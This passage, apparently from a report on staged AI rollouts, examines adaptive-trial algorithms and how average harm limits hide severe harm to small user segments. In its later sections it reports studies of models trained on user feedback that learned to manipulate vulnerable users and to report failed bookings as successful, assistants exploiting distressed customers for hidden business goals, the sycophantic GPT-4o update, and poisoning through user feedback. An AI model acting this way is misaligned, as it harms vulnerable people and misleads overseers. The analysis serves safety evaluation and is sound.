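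4. Otherwise, drop any segment whose own margin is clearly below the minimum. If the *average* margin is clearly below the minimum, at least one segment must be too, so drop the one that looks worst.
5. Discard the dropped segments' sessions and return to step 2. If the budget runs out or no segments remain, release to nobody.

Ten segments can form 1,023 release sets, but AdaGCPI tests at most ten of them because it never restores a segment it has dropped. Pooling makes it fast. If ten segments have the same margin, AdaGCPI needs about as many sessions to clear all ten as AdaGGI needs to clear one.

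Real rollouts usually produce sessions in batches. AdaGCPI can use batches without change, but AdaGGI might use a whole batch on a single segment. Curth and colleagues suggest choosing segments at random instead, with higher probability for those more likely to be good, as in Thompson sampling.

### What happened in the simulations

The first simulations had ten equal groups of patients. The drug had an effect of 0.5 in some groups and none in the others, and each observation was the group's effect plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The number of observations was unlimited, so the researchers could see how long each method took to judge every group.

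AdaGCPI finished first regardless of how many groups benefited, and it was fastest when nearly all or nearly none did. AdaGGI usually found its first good group sooner, but AdaGCPI approves all its groups at once and often did so before AdaGGI had found a second. AdaGGI would therefore be quicker for a company that wants to start with one safe segment, while AdaGCPI would reach a wide release sooner.

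The rule for choosing the next group made no difference to AdaGGI's total time, which depends on the hardest group to judge, but it did affect how quickly AdaGGI found the first good groups. When all the good groups had the same effect, the cautious rule was faster than the optimistic one, which kept switching between those groups. When one good group had an effect of 1 and the other 0.5, the optimistic rule was faster. APT, which concentrates on groups near the threshold, took longer to find good groups than sampling all groups equally.

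The optimistic rule also wasted observations on groups with highly variable outcomes, because their upper bounds stay high for longer. This could matter when testing for harm, since outcomes vary much more across sessions in a segment with a 5 percent harm rate than in one with a 0.4 percent rate. If the intervals account for variance, the cautious rule seems the better choice for a company trying to clear safe segments quickly.

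Curth and colleagues' second set of simulations imitated a breast cancer trial with three equal subgroups and a budget of 800 pairs of patients. In each pair, one patient got the new drug and the other got the established treatment, which worked 40 percent of the time. The minimum effect was 0.2, which corresponds to the new drug working 60 percent of the time, and the permitted error for approving the drug was 2.5 percent.

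They compared their algorithms with GSDS, an older design that drops poorly performing groups only at a single check halfway through the trial. The table gives the average number of groups approved and the average share of the budget used, over 1,000 simulated trials.

| Effects in the three groups | AdaGGI | AdaGCPI | GSDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 groups, 64% | 0 groups, 49% | 0.04 groups, 74% |
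| −0.2, 0, 0.2 | 0.98 groups, 63% | 1.04 groups, 61% | 1.19 groups, 64% |
| 0, 0.1, 0.3 | 1.00 groups, 55% | 2.28 groups, 55% or 89% | 2.03 groups, 50% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.27 groups, 94% | 2.99 groups, 37% | 2.98 groups, 50% |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 3 groups, 49% | 3 groups, 17% | 3 groups, 50% |

The paper gives both 55 and 89 percent for AdaGCPI in the third row. The 55 percent figure is more plausible, because AdaGCPI stops as soon as it finds a set that passes, and on average it found one after using 55 percent of the budget.

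Pooling helped most when every group had an effect of 0.2. AdaGCPI approved nearly all of them after using 37 percent of the budget. AdaGGI used 94 percent and left out about a quarter of the groups, because it ran out of patients before it could show separately that each one benefited. For the same reason, a company using AdaGGI should expect some safe segments to wait.

When the drug's effects in the three groups were 0, 0.1 and 0.3, AdaGGI approved it for only one group on average. AdaGCPI approved it for 2.28 groups on average, so in at least 28 percent of trials it approved the drug for all three, including the group it didn't help.

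### How a segment rides along with the others

A group without benefit stays in the pool when the pooled test succeeds before AdaGCPI has enough evidence to drop that group. Suppose eight of the ten groups in the first simulations have an effect of 0.5 and two have none, for an average of 0.4. Under Curth and colleagues' interval formula, ignoring random variation, the pooled test would succeed after about 16 observations per group, while dropping a group with no effect would take about 56.

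If those two groups have an effect of −0.5 instead, the average falls to 0.3, and the pooled test takes about 29 observations per group. But dropping a harmed group now takes only 13, so both groups are dropped before the pooled test can succeed. In the simulations, groups with an effect of −0.5 did not stay in the pool until the test succeeded, whereas groups with no effect had.

For harm, an effect of zero corresponds to a harm rate exactly at the limit, so including a segment like this in the release doesn't put anyone over the limit. The simulations don't show that badly harmed segments will always be dropped in time, because the simulated groups were all the same size and user segments aren't.

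This example uses the same four segments as the first, but replaces the wide intervals with the running score from the earlier sections. The score must reach 80 for a release and 10 for dropping a segment. For simplicity, the minimum margin is close to zero. The table shows roughly how many sessions from all users AdaGCPI would need on average.

| Average limit | Retired people's share | Sessions until the average passes | Sessions until retired people are dropped | Outcome for retired people |
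|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 4,600 | 1,900 | Dropped |
| 2% | 3% | 640 | 4,700 | Included |
| 2% | 20% | 3,900 | 700 | Dropped |

Their harm rate is 5 percent in every row. In the second row, the company includes them after reviewing only about 19 of their sessions, because there are too few of them to raise the average much or to provide evidence quickly. So a company can't rely on AdaGCPI to protect a small segment, especially when the limit on average harm is high.

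Even if a company knew every harm rate exactly, choosing the largest group that meets an average limit, as the trial designers prefer, would mean including harmful segments for as long as the safe ones kept the average down. With a limit of 1 percent, the company could include retired people until they made up about 12 percent of sessions.

### When the average passes by luck

AdaGCPI has a gap in its error control because it uses many of the same observations to choose a release set and to approve it. Its permitted error accounts for the number of sets it might test, but the calculation assumes that the two steps use independent evidence.

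Suppose ten equal segments all have harm rates exactly at the limit, so no release set has average harm below it. The company reviews the same number of sessions from each, drops the five that look worst and tests the other five on those same sessions. Those five look good partly by chance. A standard test with a permitted error of 5 percent would approve them about half the time. Even at 0.5 percent, AdaGCPI's correction for ten segments, the test would approve them about 13 percent of the time.

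AdaGCPI is less exposed to this problem because it requires evidence before it drops a segment and gathers new observations before the next test. In the ten-group simulations, Curth and colleagues found wrong approvals only when no group benefited, and the rate was far below the permitted 5 percent. It stayed below 5 percent even when they removed the correction for multiple tests.

They attribute this to the width of their always-valid intervals, which also weakened their algorithms in the breast cancer simulations. With effects of roughly 0, 0.05 and 0.1, GSDS approved the drug in 67 percent of trials, AdaGGI in 13 percent and AdaGCPI in 7 percent. The rates differed mainly because AdaGGI and AdaGCPI are designed to discard effects below the minimum, and partly because GSDS uses tighter intervals.

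The original intervals would be impractical for rare harms. With them, showing that average harm of 0.6 percent is below a limit of 1 percent would take about 400,000 sessions, compared with about 4,600 using the running score, so a company would have good reason to replace them. But the wide intervals may have kept wrong approvals so rare in the simulations, so the company would need another way to keep them rare.

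The company could divide the permitted error among all 1,023 possible release sets instead of ten. Curth and colleagues consider this overly conservative, but it needs only about 1.9 times as much evidence and works however the company chooses the set. The company could instead choose the set using one group of sessions and test it on new ones. That is easier to explain to an outsider and probably better when sessions are plentiful.

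### Is it fair to drop segments until the average passes?

Curth and colleagues discuss fairness mainly as a problem for AdaGGI. If two groups would benefit equally, the algorithm may recruit from one first just by chance. AdaGCPI recruits evenly from all groups still in the trial and can make a treatment available to more people sooner, but it may recommend the treatment to people who don't benefit from it.

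In a rollout, AdaGCPI's tendency to drop segments seems to me the greater concern when the product is valuable to the people it leaves out.

Suppose retired people account for 20 percent of sessions, so average harm is about 1.4 percent and fails a 1 percent limit. If the company excludes them from the release, the average falls to 0.46 percent and passes, although the assistant is no safer. The retired people in the test have borne much of the harm, and the benefit goes to everyone else.

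Withholding a dangerous product from retired people can still be right, because releasing it to them would be worse for many of them. But once the product passes on average harm, the company has less commercial reason to fix the fault, particularly if the people it excluded are few or spend little. It could reduce this problem by publishing the average for all intended users next to the average for the release set, naming the segments it excluded, and retesting them when it has a new version.

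The company must also be able to keep out any segment it excludes from the release. It can restrict access by country or subscription, but someone who uses the assistant for office work today may ask about medication tomorrow. If the segment is a type of use, the company has to block that use for everyone or accept that the release includes it.

### What regulators expect of adaptive trials

Drug regulators allow trials to change course, but they want the rules for doing so written beforehand. The main international text is E20, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry. ICH endorsed the draft for public consultation on 25 June 2025. It defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on data accumulating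 during the trial (Eglovitch, 2025, *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials*). According to the European Medicines Agency's summary, *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, the guideline covers confirmatory trials, the kind that Curth and colleagues simulate.

The draft also expects companies to justify choosing an adaptive design. In *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, Eglovitch (2026) reported in February that drug companies and European industry groups objected because this seemed to take more work than justifying a conventional trial. The industry still praised the guideline overall.

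ICH did not adopt E20 at its June 2026 meeting. The only final guideline from that meeting was an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*. ICH scheduled its next meeting for 17 and 18 November in Prague, so anyone who wants to follow E20 may need to check whether a final version has replaced the draft.

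Regulators usually cap the chance of a false discovery across the whole trial, so a drug company can't test ten groups at 5 percent each and report the one that succeeded. AdaGCPI might not meet this standard despite its good results in simulations, because its error control is only approximate.

An AI company could follow the same practice without waiting for a regulator to require it. Before the first stage, it would write down the segments, their expected shares, the limits, the permitted errors and the dates of any checks. It would also write down what evidence would lead it to drop a segment and what it would do if the budget ran out. Dropping retired people under a rule written in advance would then be part of the test. If the company decided to drop them only after seeing the results, it would need new sessions to show that average harm among the remaining users was below the limit.

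## When low average harm hides severe harm

A plan written in advance stops a company from choosing its release set to suit the results. Even with such a plan, average harm can be low while a small segment suffers severe harm.

### What an average limit guarantees

If harm can't be negative, an average limit does put some limit on every segment. A segment with share sᵢ and harm rate hᵢ adds sᵢhᵢ to the average, and the other segments can only add more. So if the average is no higher than L,

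sᵢhᵢ ≤ L, and therefore hᵢ ≤ L ÷ sᵢ.

Dividing by a small share gives a large number, so small segments get very little protection.

| Segment's share of sessions | Highest possible harm rate, 1% average limit | Highest possible harm rate, 2% average limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 4% | 8% |
| 12% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| 3% | 33% | 67% |
| 2% | 50% | 100% |

Under a 2 percent limit on the average harm rate, every session from a segment with 2 percent of sessions could be harmful if no sessions outside it were. If everyone else had a harm rate of 0.5 percent, the segment's rate could still reach about 76 percent. When reviewers grade harm on a scale with no maximum, such as money lost, a segment's harm isn't capped at 100 percent. A limit of $1 lost per session on average would let the same segment lose an average of $50 per session if nobody else lost money.

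If benefits can offset harms, low average harm does not limit how much a segment of any size can be harmed. Suppose a shopping assistant costs a 2 percent segment $100 per session and saves everyone else $3. The average gain is 94 cents per session. If both figures doubled, the average gain would double, and the assistant would look better on average even though the segment lost $200 per session. A company that judges a release by average satisfaction allows this kind of offset, because high ratings from most users can outweigh very low ones from a few.

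A less extreme case is more likely in practice. Suppose a 2 percent segment has a harm rate of 30 percent and everyone else has a rate of 0.5 percent. The average is

0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 1.09%,

which is comfortably below a 2 percent limit. In a million sessions, the small segment would have 6,000 harmful ones and everyone else 4,900, so 2 percent of use would account for more than half of the harm. Standard stopping tests share this weakness, as the CLASH simulations showed for harm to a minority.

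If the segment grows to 6 percent of use, the average rises to 2.27 percent and exceeds the limit, although the system hasn't changed. Engineers might then search the latest update for a fault that has been there since the first day. If instead half of the segment's users stop using the assistant because it keeps harming them, their share falls to about 1 percent and the average drops to 0.8 percent, which the company would see as an improvement.

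Calculating the average with fixed shares would stop these misleading movements, but the average would stay at 1.09 percent and the segment at 30 percent.

### How small a vulnerable segment can be

Some segments that matter are much smaller than 2 percent of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people showed signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment while using ChatGPT.

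| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a figure of 800 million weekly users for 2025. At that number, the first row comes to 560,000 people and each of the others to 1.2 million. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that weekly users have since grown to more than a billion. If the rates hadn't changed, there would now be at least 700,000 people in the first row and 1.5 million in each of the others.

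These rates measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT, and they are uncertain. OpenAI accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases, and warns that small changes in method can change the estimates substantially. The categories overlap. In the suicide row, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also counts implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Far more people may also be at risk than show signs of distress. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, who could make up 5 to 15 percent of the population, were among the most vulnerable to a chatbot that constantly agrees with them.

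Even so, the figures show that a limit on average harm can do little for people in crisis. If ChatGPT responded badly to every message with signs of suicidal thoughts, average harm per message would rise by 0.05 percentage points. A limit would have to be below 0.05 percent to constrain those responses at all.

OpenAI's later post, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reports that safe responses improved by 50 percent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16 percent in those about harming others. It gives no new rates, and readers can't convert these gains into harm rates without the starting levels.

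In August 2026, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured something closer to a segment's harm rate. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 variants of AI models and 157 invented users in crisis, and had automated judges score the replies. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82 percent of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in 2 to 36 percent. Many of the invented users were deliberately difficult cases, so the rates for real users are probably different.

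Suppose, though, that only 0.01 percent of all conversations were like the simulated ones. An improvement from 82 to 2 percent would then lower average harm by 0.008 percentage points. No ordinary test of the average would detect that change or a deterioration of the same size.

Averages can also divert attention from a small group of heavy users, who may be the ones to worry about. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that fewer than 2 percent of them use it for more than three hours without a break (Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026)). When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. That doesn't prove that heavy use caused the problems,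 since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more.

On the day OpenAI released its report, the nonprofit Youth AI Safety Institute published *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which tested what happens when a teenager is in trouble. Testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, describes the dispute that followed. OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced any alert. Neither argument depends on how the average teenager uses ChatGPT.

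### Frequent harm and grave harm

Severe harm can mean frequent harm to a particular group or a single terrible event. A company needs different methods to find each kind.

Frequent harm is easy to find once reviewers sample the affected segment. If 30 percent of a segment's sessions are harmful, a sample of ten has a 97 percent chance of including at least one harmful session. With ten segments, the running score described earlier would raise an alarm after about 23 sessions from that segment. But if the segment makes up only 2 percent of all sessions, reviewers would have to read more than 1,100 random sessions to collect those 23.

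Grave but rare harm is slow to find however the company divides its reviews. Suppose reviewers read n sessions and find no harm. If the true harm rate were h, the probability of that result would be (1 − h)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives h ≈ 3/n when h is small,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean sessions, the harm rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent. To show that an assistant empties someone's bank account in fewer than one session in 100,000, a company needs 300,000 sessions without a single case. At 200 sessions a day, a reviewer would take about six years to read them. If one case does turn up, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs around 475,000 sessions instead.

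Adaptive sampling doesn't help much here. Until the first case appears, every segment has the same record of no harm, so the results give no reason to sample one more than another. Showing separately that each of ten segments meets the limit would take three million sessions.

A company might account for severity by giving grave events more weight in the average. Suppose it counts an emptied account as 1,000 times as bad as a wrong order, and an account is emptied once in 100,000 sessions. These events then add one percentage point to average harm. But a sample of 10,000 sessions has a 90 percent chance of containing none, in which case the measured average omits that point. If the sample contains one, the measured average jumps by ten points. The weighting is sensible in principle, but the resulting average is nearly useless for deciding whether to stop or continue a rollout.

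OpenAI has run into this problem in its A/B tests, which give a new model to a small number of users before launch and compare its results with the old model's. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) warns that bad responses in sensitive situations are so rare, and these tests so small, that the measurements have "wide error bars". Suppose a model responds badly to 5 percent of the messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts, which amounts to about 25 in every million messages of all kinds. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting that a new version had halved this number, with a 5 percent risk of a false positive, the company would need about two million messages from each version.

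A company that knows which situations are dangerous can use fewer test conversations by testing those situations directly. The overall rate of a grave event is the frequency of the situation multiplied by the rate of bad responses within it. If 0.05 percent of conversations involve suicidal thoughts, and 300 test conversations about suicidal thoughts produce no bad response, the rate of bad responses in such conversations is probably below 1 percent. The overall rate is then below one in 200,000. Reaching the same result with randomly drawn sessions would take 600,000 sessions with no bad response. The test conversations have to be realistic for this method to work.

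The shortcut works because severe harm that looks rare across all users may be fairly frequent in a tiny segment. It fails for harm that could happen to anyone, or that arises in a situation nobody has thought of.

### When the average is enough

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, call a situation *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much and developers can correct the system before bad decisions add up to lasting damage. In a low-stakes situation, average behaviour is all that matters.

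The formal version compares the system with one that behaves as intended. It asks for a total loss that grows no faster than

ρ × k × √T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can correct it, and T is the total number of decisions. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks over time. But this is reassuring only if ρ × k, the damage that can happen before a correction, is small compared with what is at stake.

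A company can estimate ρ × k for its own product. Suppose a fault lasts for 10,000 sessions before the company repairs it. If the worst the assistant can do in a session is order an unwanted $40 kettle, the damage is at most $400,000, which the company can refund. If another assistant with the same harm rate can transfer $20,000 of savings to a stranger, the damage could reach $200 million.

Average harm is a reasonable test for the kettle assistant, provided the company would notice the fault. If it watches only the average, a fault in a 2 percent segment may go undetected, and so uncorrected, for months, which makes k very large. A company that wants to argue that its product is low-stakes therefore needs some way to learn about problems in small segments, even if it sets no separate limit for those segments.

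Decisions that each look low-stakes can also add up when they affect the same person. A hundred wrong orders could cost one retired person a month's income, and thousands of friendly messages could leave someone emotionally dependent.

No later correction can undo a death. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters could only count the cases they learned of, and a crisis during a conversation isn't proof that the conversation caused it. Among 800 million weekly users, 50 cases amount to one in 16 million. An average could not have revealed these cases, which are serious even though they are rare.

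Session data may show no harm when the victim is someone other than the user. Suppose one session in 100,000 produces a scam message that reaches 10,000 people, and 1 percent of them lose money. Only 0.001 percent of sessions are harmful, but there are 100 victims for every 100,000 sessions. The scammer may well give the session a good rating. Dividing users into segments doesn't solve this, because the victims aren't users.

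Companies look for such cases in other ways. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules since it began reporting threats publicly in February 2024. One was an organised crime group, reportedly based in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to work more efficiently. OpenAI may also contact the police if human reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, according to its *Helping people when they need it most*. Some threats become clear only across several conversations that each look harmless alone. To catch these, ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes of earlier warning signs, OpenAI said in May 2026.

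A few users can also harm others through the product. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model give false information to everyone, if the developer trains on that feedback. The harm would then appear in segments that did not cause it.

Some people would object to letting a benefit for most users outweigh harm to the rest, even if all the harm is reversible and falls on users. The best argument for allowing it is that someone who didn't know which segment they would belong to might choose the system with the lowest average harm, because it would give them the lowest expected harm. Refusing every such trade would also block almost any product, because with enough segments, at least one will nearly always do worse.

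That argument works well when everyone faces a similar risk, because the average is then close to each person's own risk. In the example with the 2 percent segment, the average is 1.09 percent, but most people face a risk of 0.5 percent and a few face 30 percent. Many of those few could have told the company which group they were in. The trade is hardest to defend when the same people lose with every update. It is easier to defend if the company actually compensates the people who lose, or if different groups lose each time, so that most people gain over the years.

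### Models that learn to target a minority

In the examples so far, the small segment was harmed by accident, but training can also create such a segment. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they trained chatbots to get good ratings from simulated users.

The researchers started mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In the most relevant experiment, the model acted as a therapist for people with problems such as gambling, smoking or theft. Each round of training had four steps.

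1. The model replied to a new set of simulated users, each with a written background and a message asking for help.
2. A second language model took the user's side and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They trained the model on those examples, then began again, until the ratings stopped rising.

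Some simulated users were vulnerable. Their backgrounds described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they highly rated replies that encouraged their harmful habits. The others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

This follows from the training, which scored the model on its average rating across users. The model's treatment of vulnerable users had no effect on anyone else's rating, so any extra approval from that 2 percent raised the average. The highest score therefore went to a model that could tell the two groups apart. A limit on average harm is a poor defence against this, because average harm would be only 2 percent even if every conversation with a vulnerable user were harmful and no others were.

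Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues ran benchmarks for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear. After training on users of whom 2 percent were vulnerable, the model scored the same as before. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations, even when those examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. In another experiment, a model that handled bookings learned to report failed bookings as successful. When the researchers had a separate model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false reports stopped, but the booking model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

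Dividing users into segments might not have exposed the harm. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were vulnerable, and the researchers varied how the model could identify them. In one, the only clue was a favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned to use it faster than it had learned to use descriptions of gullible people. A company would be unlikely to make people who like red a segment. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to infer who was vulnerable during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and, by mistake, in 20 percent of conversations with the others. These results are another reason to define segments by use, for example by whether the user asks for permission to do something dangerous.

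The study's users were all simulated. Those that rewarded bad advice did so because the researchers designed them to, and the researchers chose the 2 percent share rather than estimating it. Williams and colleagues set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it does. They found similar behaviour when they trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are also small by today's standards.

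More recently, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested current models, without any special training, as assistants on business websites. A business can give its assistant a hidden goal, such as persuading customers to accept a $150 travel voucher instead of a $420 refund. For each of 540 everyday decisions, the researchers recorded which option a model recommended without a hidden goal, then made the other option its goal. Each customer either mentioned a difficulty, such as having very little money, or stated the opposite.

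Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money problems to do it. GPT-6.1 Sol, the one model that resisted, pushed the goal in at most 2.1 percent of replies. Among the nine open models, the share of replies that pushed the option rose from 13.9 percent without the goal to 54.1 percent with it. The goal also led models to use a customer's situation as leverage more often, and this increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for people short of money than for people who weren't, and 6.7 points larger for anxious people than for calm ones. Customers who said they didn't understand the subject fared slightly better than those who said they understood it.

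In these experiments the harm depends on the business as well as the customer, so a developer that sells its model to many businesses may need segments for both. The harm is also hard to detect. The best detectors, which Jiang and colleagues trained for the purpose, identified exploitative replies with 79 percent accuracy, while untrained AI judges averaged 62 percent at most. Customers may not notice the harm either. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and others in which GPT-4o-based advisers with a hidden objective raised people's odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, yet people still rated the advisers as helpful.

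Ratings are therefore a poor measure of this kind of harm. It is better to measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) did this in experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

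In 2025, a model trained in a similar way to those in these simulations reached real users. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

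According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy under control.

OpenAI had first tested the update on a small number of users. It judged the results by aggregate measures (ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use), which looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people in the test were also more likely to come back daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but its release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

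OpenAI's account shows that good aggregate results came before a bad release, and that, in the company's own judgement, the A/B tests lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail. It doesn't prove that OpenAI should have split its results by segment. It includes no results for any segment, no mention of whether anyone looked for them, and no harm rate, either overall or for vulnerable people.

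Splitting the same measures by segment might even have made the results look better. If vulnerable users enjoyed the flattery more than others did, they would have given higher ratings and returned more often. The company's first mistake was measuring approval rather than harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that at the time it wasn't searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so it had no harm rate to average or split.

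The correction was fast by most standards but incomplete. OpenAI restored a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, later included among the updates that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Altman also acknowledged serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". GPT-5, a less validating model, replaced that version in August.

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. The next month, those tests and early A/B results both suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant might be slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, though OpenAI had low statistical confidence in the A/B result. OpenAI was now testing for the right kind of harm, but its A/B test was still too small to establish before launch whether the new model was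 worse. It released the model and continued measuring.

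## Combining an average limit with limits for each segment

An average limit gives small segments very little protection, and a strict limit on every segment can take more sessions than a company has. A company can avoid much of both problems by setting two limits, with the segment limit looser than the average limit:

average harm < L, and every segment's harm rate < τ, where τ is larger than L.

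Each limit covers cases that the other misses. Suppose the average limit L is 2 percent and the segment limit τ is 5 percent. By itself, the average limit guarantees a harm rate under 5 percent only for a segment with more than 40 percent of all sessions (2 ÷ 5), so smaller segments depend on the segment limit. Without the average limit, every segment could have a harm rate of 4.9 percent and the system would still pass.

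### Why the segment limit should be looser

The number of sessions needed to clear a segment depends on how far its harm rate is below the limit. The table applies the minimum from Kaufmann and colleagues to segments with a 1 percent harm rate, allowing a 5 percent chance of error.

| Segment limit | Sessions to clear one segment | Sessions to clear ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 850 | 8,500 |
| 3% | 290 | 2,900 |
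| 5% | 107 | 1,070 |
| 10% | 37 | 370 |

Raising the limit from 2 to 5 percent cuts the minimum number of sessions by almost seven eighths. In practice, the running score described earlier needs about 1,400 sessions.

The company doesn't need extra sessions to test the average. If the ten segments are equal in size, taking 107 sessions from each gives a balanced sample of 1,070, and showing that average harm is below 2 percent takes only 850. Raising the segment limit beyond about 6 percent doesn't reduce the total any further, because the average test then needs more sessions than the segment tests do.

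Each test can also use the full 5 percent error allowance, because a system that breaks a limit can be approved only if it passes the test for that limit.

The drawback is that a segment with a 4.9 percent harm rate passes under this rule. The company should decide what harm rate it could defend to the people in the worst segment before it works out how many sessions it can collect. It can also tighten the limit as the rollout grows, perhaps from 5 percent in a first stage with a few thousand users to 3 percent in a later stage that produces plenty of sessions from every segment.

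### Choosing among several versions

A company may have several candidate versions but be able to release only one. Mukherjee and Moharir (2026), in *Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits*, study a similar problem. Each option has several attributes, and an option is *feasible* if the mean of every attribute is above a threshold. The goal is to find the feasible option with the highest average. One of their examples is an advertiser who wants the best advert that performs acceptably with every demographic group.

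In a rollout, the options are versions of the assistant, the attributes are user segments, and lower numbers are better. The table shows three invented versions, with a limit of 3 percent for each segment.

| Segment (share) | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers (60%) | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Office workers (25%) | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Students (12%) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
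| Retired people (3%) | 5.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Average harm | 0.60% | 0.76% | 0.90% |

A company that looked only at average harm would choose A, and one that looked only at the worst segment would choose C. A company using the combined rule would choose B, because A exceeds the limit for at least one segment and B has lower average harm than C.

Mukherjee and Moharir's algorithm, FCSR (Feasibility Constrained Successive Rejects), works within a fixed budget and drops one version per round until one remains. It first sets aside part of the budget as a reserve, divided equally among the versions. In each round, every remaining version goes through three phases:

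1. **Uniform phase.** Review the same number of sessions from every segment, to measure the average.
2. **Risky phase.** Use APT, the thresholding rule described earlier, to review the segments that look closest to the limit. This helps to expose versions with a good average and one bad segment.
3. **Feasibility phase.** If a segment appears to be over the limit, keep reviewing it until it appears to be under, or until the version's reserve runs out.

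If all of a version's segments appear to pass, its score is its average harm. Otherwise, its score is the harm rate of its worst segment. The algorithm drops the version with the highest score and shares out what is left of its reserve. It therefore always drops a version that appears infeasible before one that appears feasible. If the last version also appears infeasible, the algorithm chooses none. In the experiments, the three phases used 56, 24 and 20 percent of the budget.

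The feasibility phase keeps a few unlucky early results from eliminating a good version. It also makes the final figures look too good, because reviewers stop as soon as a segment seems safe. With a large enough reserve, even a segment exactly at the limit will eventually appear to be under it. A company should treat the algorithm's choice as provisional and test that version on new sessions.

The problem's difficulty depends on three quantities. K is the number of versions, and a segment's gap is the distance between its harm rate and the limit.

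- The first measures how hard it is to tell the winner from feasible or infeasible versions with worse averages. It is the largest value of i ÷ Δᵢ², where i is a version's rank by average harm and Δᵢ is the difference between its average and the winner's.
- The second measures how hard it is to confirm that the winner is feasible. It is K ÷ ln K times the largest value of 1 ÷ gap² among the winner's segments.
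- The third measures how hard it is to expose the infeasible versions. For each one, add up 1 ÷ gap² over its segments, then multiply the largest total by K.

The overall hardness H is the largest of the three. With a large enough budget of T sessions, the probability of a wrong answer is at most

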